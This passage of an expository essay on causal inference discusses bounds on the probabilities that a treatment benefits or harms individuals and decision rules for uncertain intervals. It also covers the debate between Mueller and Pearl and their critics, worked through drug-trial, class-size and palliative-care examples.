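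Imbens and Rubin (1997), in *Bayesian inference for causal effects in randomized experiments with noncompliance*, developed Bayesian methods for the same problem. Lee, Feller and Rabe-Hesketh (2023), in *Instrumental Variables Analysis of Randomized Experiments with One-Sided Noncompliance*, showed how to reproduce that analysis with current software when only patients assigned to the treatment can deviate from their assignment. The cholestyramine trial has this form and is simple enough that the effect of the prior can be worked out by hand.

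In the drug group, 31.5 per cent of patients neither took the drug nor improved, and 7.3 per cent improved without taking it. The trial cannot show what share of the former would have improved with the drug, or what share of the latter would have failed to improve with it. If we give the probabilities of the sixteen patient types a Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for probabilities that add up to 1, and exclude the types who could get the drug while on placebo, the posterior distributions of these two shares are identical to their priors, whether the trial has 337 patients or a million.

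Suppose that three investigators all expect the drug to harm half of the 7.3 per cent but disagree about the 31.5 per cent. With unlimited data and the same frequencies, they would reach these estimates:

| Expected share of the 31.5 per cent whom the drug would help | Estimated average effect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.71 |

The effect is identified for compliers, so all three investigators would agree on 0.76, and the influence of their priors on that figure would disappear as the trial grew.

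Even with a prior that looks neutral, a posterior interval can exclude effects that the data allow. With a uniform prior from 0 to 100 per cent on each of the two unknown shares, the central 95 per cent of the posterior runs from 0.43 to 0.75 even with unlimited data, while the sharp bounds are 0.39 and 0.78. In one simulation in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016), intervals from the central 90 per cent of simulated draws contained the whole range between the true bounds only about 66 per cent of the time.

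Richardson, Evans and Robins also give an example in which the posterior is highly sensitive to the prior on compliance types. They recommend rewriting the model to separate the quantities the data can determine from those they cannot. For cholestyramine, the data can determine the figures of 31.5 and 7.3 per cent but not the shares of people the drug would help or harm. A reader who disagrees with an investigator's prior for those shares can then replace it without repeating the rest of the analysis.

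## When the bounds are narrow enough to decide

An interval is narrow enough to decide a choice if the same action is best at every value in it. A court that requires the probability of necessity (PN) to exceed 0.5 can decide a case if the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.95, but not if it runs from 0.48 to 0.52. A doctor's threshold depends on how much weight she gives to the patients a treatment would kill compared with those it would save, since the law doesn't set one for her.

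### How wide an interval a trial gives

Suppose a randomised trial finds survival rates of p₁ with a drug and p₀ without it. The benefit is the share of patients who would survive only with the drug (the probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS), and the harm is the share who would survive only without it. The benefit minus the harm equals p₁ − p₀.

The benefit is at least max(0, p₁ − p₀) and at most min(p₁, 1 − p₀). If the drug raises survival, the width of the interval is

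min(p₁, 1 − p₀) − (p₁ − p₀) = min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

If the drug lowers survival, the lower bound is 0 and the width is min(p₁, 1 − p₀). In both cases the width is the smallest of p₁, p₀, 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₀. A rate and its complement add up to 1, so one of them is at most 0.5, and so is the width. The interval for the harm has the same width because the harm differs from the benefit by a known amount.

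The interval is widest when half of the patients survive in each arm. It shrinks to a point only if everybody or nobody survives in one of the arms, which Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call "a most unusual state of affairs". Rare outcomes give narrow intervals. If 2 per cent of patients die with the drug and 5 per cent die without it, the drug saves between 3 and 5 per cent of patients and kills between 0 and 2 per cent. Even with intervals this narrow, the drug could kill nobody or kill two patients for every five it saves.

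### One trial result, two kinds of response

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a new drug for a deadly disease. The data come from a trial and from a survey of patients who decided for themselves whether to take the drug:

| Survivors | Trial, with drug | Trial, without drug | Chose the drug | Declined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 489 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 378 of 1,400 | 420 of 600 |
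| Men | 490 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,400 | 420 of 600 |

In the trial, about 49 per cent of each sex survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it. In both sexes, therefore, between 28 and 49 per cent benefit, meaning they would survive only with the drug, and between 0 and 21 per cent are harmed, meaning they would survive only without it. Mueller and Pearl then add the survey and apply Tian and Pearl's formulas, which give exact values for both shares in each sex.

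Men who declined the drug and survived make up 21 per cent of all men, which is also the survival rate without the drug in the trial, so none of the men who chose the drug would have survived without it. Similarly, men who took the drug and survived make up 49 per cent of all men, which equals the survival rate with the drug, so none of the men who declined it would have survived with it.

Women who declined the drug and survived also make up 21 per cent of all women, so again no taker would have survived without it. But women who took the drug and survived make up only 18.9 per cent of all women, while 48.9 per cent would survive if all of them took it. The other 30 points must come from the decliners, who are exactly 30 per cent of women, so all of them would have survived with the drug.

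| | Saved by the drug | Killed by it | Survive either way | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 27.9% | 0 | 21% | 51.1% |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 0 | 30% |

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has reason to worry. Whether the survey should change anyone's treatment depends on the weight given to harm. If one harm counts as much as λ benefits, a doctor treats when the probability of benefit exceeds λ times the probability of harm. On the trial results alone, the case for treatment is weakest when the harm is 0.21 and the benefit 0.49. If λ is below 0.49/0.21, or about 2.3, every value in the interval favours treating everybody, and the survey makes no difference. If λ is above 2.3, the trial results alone do not settle the question, but with the survey added the doctor treats women and not men.

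The same calculation works for any trial in which the drug raises survival. The trial settles the matter in favour of treatment if λ is less than the larger of

p₁/p₀ and (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁).

For the drug that reduces deaths from 5 to 2 per cent, the limit is 2.5.

However, withholding the drug from all men is a poor policy. When men choose for themselves, 70 per cent survive, compared with 49 per cent if all men take the drug and 21 per cent if none do. Mueller and Pearl calculate that a marker for the men whom the drug would kill could raise male survival to 70 per cent. By their own figures, a man's preference is already such a marker. Women do better if all of them take the drug, because only 39.9 per cent survive when they choose for themselves.

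The answers are exact because the data only just pass the compatibility test for combining a trial with a survey. If 20 per cent of men in the control arm had survived instead of 21, no population could have produced the figures, since 21 per cent of men in the survey declined the drug and survived. For women, one more survivor in the drug arm would make the data incompatible. With 490 survivors instead of 489, the trial would imply that 51.0 per cent of women die with the drug, but 51.1 per cent of women in the survey took it and died. The difference between 489 and 490 therefore matters, although Mueller and Pearl write that it "wasn't necessary". Even if the men's figures were the true rates, sampling error would make the data incompatible in about three quarters of repeated studies of this size.

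The bounds widen slowly as survival in the control arm rises. If 25 per cent of men had survived in that arm, the benefit would be between 45 and 49 per cent and the harm between 21 and 25 per cent, so the warning to men does not depend on the figures coinciding exactly.

With survey data, a doctor can also learn that the possible harm is too small to change her decision. Dawid and Senn combine the same trial rates with different records, in which 20 per cent of people take the drug and survive, 50 per cent take it and die, 10 per cent decline and survive, and 20 per cent decline and die. The probability of benefit is then between 28 and 40 per cent, and the probability of harm between 0 and 12 per cent. A doctor with λ = 3 could not decide from the trial alone, but she can now treat without knowing the exact probabilities, because even if the harm is 12 per cent, the benefit is 40 per cent,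 more than three times as large.

Mueller and Pearl also question the "number needed to treat", which trialists define as the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome. Trialists compute it as 1/(p₁ − p₀), which is 3.6 for the men. Mueller and Pearl argue that "prevent" is counterfactual, so the correct figure is 1 divided by the benefit, or 2.0. Treating 100 of these men would save 49 and kill 21, so a doctor must treat about two men to save one, but 3.6 to gain one survivor overall. The smaller number is misleading unless the doctor also knows the harm.

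### A payoff for each response type

Ang Li and Pearl proposed a more general form of this weighting in 2019, called unit selection. The problem is to choose which people or groups to treat when each response type has its own payoff. According to Mueller, they derive bounds on the average payoff, which is the sum of the four types' shares, each weighted by its payoff.

Let B be the benefit, and let b, h, a and n be the gains from treating someone who is saved, harmed, always survives or never survives. The average gain is

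bB + h(B − p₁ + p₀) + a(p₁ − B) + n(1 − p₀ − B).

A perfect trial leaves only B unknown, and B enters the average gain with the coefficient b + h − a − n. If that coefficient is zero, B drops out and the trial gives the average gain exactly. According to Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Li and Pearl call this condition gain equality. Otherwise the average gain is linear in B, so the analyst only has to compute it at the two ends of B's interval. If it has the same sign at both ends, the choice is settled.

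Gain equality holds whenever the payoff depends only on the action and on what happens afterwards. Suppose a telephone company is considering a discount for its customers. A customer who stays is worth £100, and the discount costs £20 if she stays. The offer gains £80 from a customer who stays only because of it, loses £20 on one who would have stayed anyway, and makes no difference with one who leaves anyway. It loses £100 on a customer who would have stayed but leaves because the offer reminds her that her contract has ended. Gain equality holds here because 80 − 100 = −20 + 0. If 70 per cent of customers stay with the offer and 50 per cent without it, the average gain is 0.7 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = £6, whatever the mix of types.

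Now suppose the company also assigns a cost of £50 to each loyal customer its offer drives away. That cost depends on what the customer would have done without the offer, so gain equality fails. Between 0 and 30 per cent of customers may be of this type, so the average gain can be anything from £6 to −£9, and the experiment no longer settles the choice.

A weight of λ > 1 in the drug example has the same effect, because it makes a death caused by the drug count as worse than a death for lack of it. Sarvet and Stensrud discuss a 2022 proposal by Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang, who read the medical maxim "first, do no harm" in this way, to mean that a doctor should be more concerned to avoid errors of commission than omission.

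### Rules for an unsettled choice

When different values in the interval favour different actions, the decision maker needs a further rule. Consider a doctor with λ = 3 who has only the trial data on Mueller and Pearl's drug. If H is the probability of harm, the net gain from treating is (H + 0.28) − 3H = 0.28 − 2H, which lies between −0.14 and 0.28. The net gain from not treating is zero.

One rule, maximin, is to choose the action with the best worst case. Treatment could turn out worse than no treatment, so the doctor withholds the drug. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is how far it falls short of the best action, given the true value. The doctor's regret is at most 0.14 if she treats and at most 0.28 if she does not, so under this rule she treats.

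| Weight of a harm (λ) | Net gain from treating, trial alone | Maximin | Minimax regret | Net gain for men, trial and survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 to 0.28 | treat | treat | 0.07 |
| 3 | −0.14 to 0.28 | do not treat | treat | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.35 to 0.28 | do not treat | do not treat | −0.35 |

With two actions, minimax regret means treating if the midpoint of the interval is above zero. This explains why Dawid and Senn describe Li and Pearl as taking midpoints, while Sarvet and Stensrud describe them as minimising regret. A Bayesian who considers every value in the interval equally likely would make the same choice. In the middle row, men would get the drug under this rule, but the survey then reverses the decision. Such a rule therefore can't replace data that could narrow the interval.

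Sarvet and Stensrud object that these rules can disagree no matter how large the sample is, which gives the investigator one more arbitrary choice. They add that someone who cares only about average outcomes does not have this problem, which is true for a perfect trial. But when patients do not follow their assignment, even the average effect may be known only to within an interval that includes zero, as with flu shots, and then everybody needs such a rule.

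### Bounding the harm

Measured characteristics can narrow the bounds on the share of people a treatment harms. In each group of people with the same characteristics, that share is at least max(0, p₀ − p₁) and at most min(p₀, 1 − p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a good outcome without and with the treatment. Averaging these bounds over the groups gives bounds for the whole population. Nathan Kallus's 2022 paper *What's the Harm?* studies these bounds, and Dawid and Senn derive equivalent ones.

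Suppose that half of the patients in a trial are young and half are old, and that the overall survival rates are again 49 and 21 per cent:

| | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 30% | 0 to 10% |
| Old | 8% | 12% | 4 to 12% |
| All, ignoring age | 49% | 21% | 0 to 21% |
| All, averaging over age groups | 49% | 21% | 2 to 11% |

Knowing that the harm is at most 11 per cent raises the limit on λ from 2.3 to about 3.5. But the table supports giving the drug only to the young rather than to everybody. The drug lowers survival among the old, so this policy raises overall survival from 49 to 51 per cent.

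The lower bound on harm can exceed zero only if some group does worse on average with the drug, and an ordinary comparison of survival rates would already reveal that group. Unlike that comparison, the upper bound limits how much harm a favourable average could hide. The young do better on average with the drug, and if only they take it, it kills at most 5 per cent of all patients.

### Small classes

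Mueller applies the combined bounds to the Tennessee class-size experiment. In second grade, 79.1 per cent of pupils in small classes got a high mathematics score, compared with 74.6 per cent in regular classes. On these figures alone, between 4.5 and 25.4 per cent of pupils would get a high score only in a small class. Adding data from schools outside the experiment narrows the range to between 12.6 and 23.5 per cent. Mueller suggests that Tennessee might have spent more on small classes had it known that at least 12.6 per cent of pupils benefited.

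The harm rises with the benefit, because the difference between them must stay at 4.5 points. If at least 12.6 per cent of pupils benefit, then at least 8.1 per cent would get a high score only in a regular class. The new lower bound would not change the decision of a state that counts a gain and a loss equally, but a state that gives losses more than about 1.6 times the weight of gains should refuse to pay for small classes.

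There is also a reason to distrust the lower bound. It equals the share of high scores in the outside schools, 87.2 per cent, minus the 74.6 per cent in the experiment's regular classes. In the outside schools, 89.5 per cent of pupils in regular classes scored high. If both sets of pupils came from one population, only about 12 per cent of the outside pupils in small classes would have scored high in a regular class. In their small classes, 77.9 per cent of them scored high. Schools are unlikely to have picked out the pupils who needed small classes so accurately. A simpler explanation is that the outside schools had stronger pupils or better teaching.

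The data still pass the compatibility test. Mueller acknowledges that the schools in the experiment started with slightly lower scores than the state average. He also had complete records for only 15 pupils from outside schools whose classes met the experiment's limit of 17 pupils for a small class, so he raised the limit for those schools to 20.

Dawid and Senn argue that such differences between studies are normal, even among trials. They cite the TARGET study, in which arthritis patients received either lumiracoxib or naproxen at some centres and either lumiracoxib or ibuprofen at others. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, yet their patients differed at the start, and the results for patients on lumiracoxib also differed between the parts.

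This matters more for bounds on harm than for a decision based on the average effect. A doctor who wants the most survivors needs only the sign of the effect to carry over from the trial to her patient. Researchers rely on this kind of transfer when they compare two formulations of a drug in healthy young volunteers and apply the ratio of the absorbed amounts to frail elderly patients. The combined bounds, however, require both populations to have the same rates and the same share of people who want each treatment.

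### Home care for the dying

In Zaffalon and colleagues' case study on palliative care, the intervals are narrow enough to rank several measures that might allow more patients to die at home instead of in hospital. PNS is between 0.30 and 0.31 for home assistance and at most 0.10 for the alternatives. Their method, repeated expectation-maximisation, can make an interval too narrow, but the error would have to be large to close the gap between 0.10 and 0.30.

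Zaffalon and colleagues infer that making home assistance available to every patient would reduce hospital deaths by 30 per cent. This does not follow, because PNS is a share of all patients, not of hospital deaths. If 60 per cent of patients die in hospital, a fall of 30 percentage points would halve hospital deaths. PNS also leaves out any patients who would die at home only without the assistance, and their deaths in hospital would offset part of the reduction.

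Extending home assistance also changes nothing for the patients who already receive it. If half of the patients who benefit from it already have it, the fall is at most about 15 points. If more than two thirds of them do, the fall is less than about 10 points, and one of the alternatives might achieve more. A health service needs to know how much the share of patients who die at home would change if everybody had assistance. This is a prediction about an intervention and involves no counterfactual probability.

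The study's records came from a simulation of a fitted network, not directly from patients. The narrow interval therefore describes that network, and it applies to real patients only to the extent that the network represents them accurately.

### Does choosing a treatment require counterfactuals?

Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". They think a doctor should compare the chances of recovery with and without treatment among patients similar to her own, and choose the option with the higher chance. No other rule that uses the same information can produce more recoveries.

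They treat a patient's response type like any other characteristic whose value is unknown. If a doctor averaged the recovery rates for each possible value, weighted by how common that value is, she would get the overall recovery rates she started with. Averaging over response types gives p₁ and p₀ in the same way, so the types add nothing to the decision if every death counts equally.

If deaths do not count equally, the decisions can differ. Dawid and Senn apply λ = 3 to the men in Mueller and Pearl's example. The benefit of 0.49 is less than three times the harm of 0.21, so the doctor withholds the drug, and 21 per cent of the men survive instead of the 49 per cent who would have survived with it. Dawid and Senn find it hard to regard this as ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud argue more generally that "more people will die" under a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm.

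Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die could accept that consequence. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the maxim does not oblige doctors to share that view. In medical ethics, a doctor is judged by whether she took due care, and doctors routinely prescribe a treatment that works as well on average as the standard one, even though some patients may do worse on it. They also point out that nobody can check afterwards whether a policy spared the patients it was meant to spare, because those patients' response types remain unknown.

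Mueller and Pearl argue that a "counterfactual approach is vital for effective decision-making policies" in a reply that Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) quote and answer in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. Mueller and Pearl compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which are useful even in calculations about real quantities. Their main evidence is the drug example, in which the average effect of 28 points does not reveal that the drug kills men, while the counterfactual analysis shows that it kills 21 per cent of them.

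Sarvet and Stensrud answer that this comparison is unfair, because Mueller and Pearl use the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. The survey shows what people choose, and a patient's intention is a characteristic like age or sex. Trial and survey together give the average effect for each intention:

| | Death rate with the drug | Death rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who want the drug | 30% | 100% |
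| Men who do not | 100% | 30% |

Ordinary death rates show both the harm to men and the remedy, which is to ask each man what he wants. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, the lower bound on harm within each intention group is either zero or the amount by which the drug lowers average survival. A counterfactual analysis can therefore prove harm only when the drug lowers average survival in one of the two groups, which an analysis of averages would also detect.

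The theorem is about whether harm exists, so people who accept it can still disagree about how much harm should count. An unconscious man cannot say what he wants, and two doctors who agree on every number in the example could disagree about treating him. A doctor with λ = 3 would withhold the drug, and a doctor who wants the most survivors would give it.

Mueller and Pearl have a better argument in a simpler case. Ten per cent of patients die in each arm of a trial, and the drug also relieves pain. These results are consistent with the drug affecting nobody's survival, or with it saving 10 per cent of patients and killing another 10 per cent. Mueller and Pearl expect the second possibility to deter patients who can bear the pain. But a patient who knows nothing about which group she is in has a 10 per cent chance of dying whether or not she takes the drug, so the risk of death alone gives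 her no reason to refuse the pain relief.

The two possibilities differ in what further research could achieve. If the drug affects nobody's survival, no test could help doctors prescribe it better. If it saves some patients and kills others, a test that told them apart could prevent every death. Bounds that prove substantial harm and benefit are therefore a reason to look for a marker, even for a doctor who keeps prescribing by average survival until someone finds one. Mueller adds that a patient may have a clue about how the drug would affect her, such as a relative who took it and recovered.

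### Preferences that go in a circle

With more than two treatments, minimising counterfactual harm can lead to inconsistent choices. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, show this with an invented example about latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best): death within a year, resistance to strong antibiotics, resistance to weak antibiotics, continued latent infection, a cure with side effects, and a cure without side effects.

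| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Trials do not show how the same patient would fare under different treatments, so each comparison gives an interval for the share of patients who do better. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. But going untreated is better than taking weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6.

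No patient has the same outcome under two treatments, so in each comparison the patients who are not better off are worse off. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Most of her patients would then have been better off untreated. Each interval is narrow enough to decide between two treatments, but the comparisons together do not identify a best treatment.

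Expected utility cannot produce such a circle, because it gives each treatment a single number. If the utilities are the ranks, all three treatments are equally good. A doctor who wants above all to avoid deaths would give death a much lower utility and prefer either antibiotic to no treatment.

The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients are better or worse off but ignores by how much, and because the standard of comparison changes at each step. Li and Pearl's payoffs could avoid the circle if a decision maker assigned a payoff to each treatment for every possible combination of a patient's three outcomes. Each treatment would then again have one average payoff, and the averages would form a consistent order. But the trials would determine those averages only to within intervals, which might overlap.
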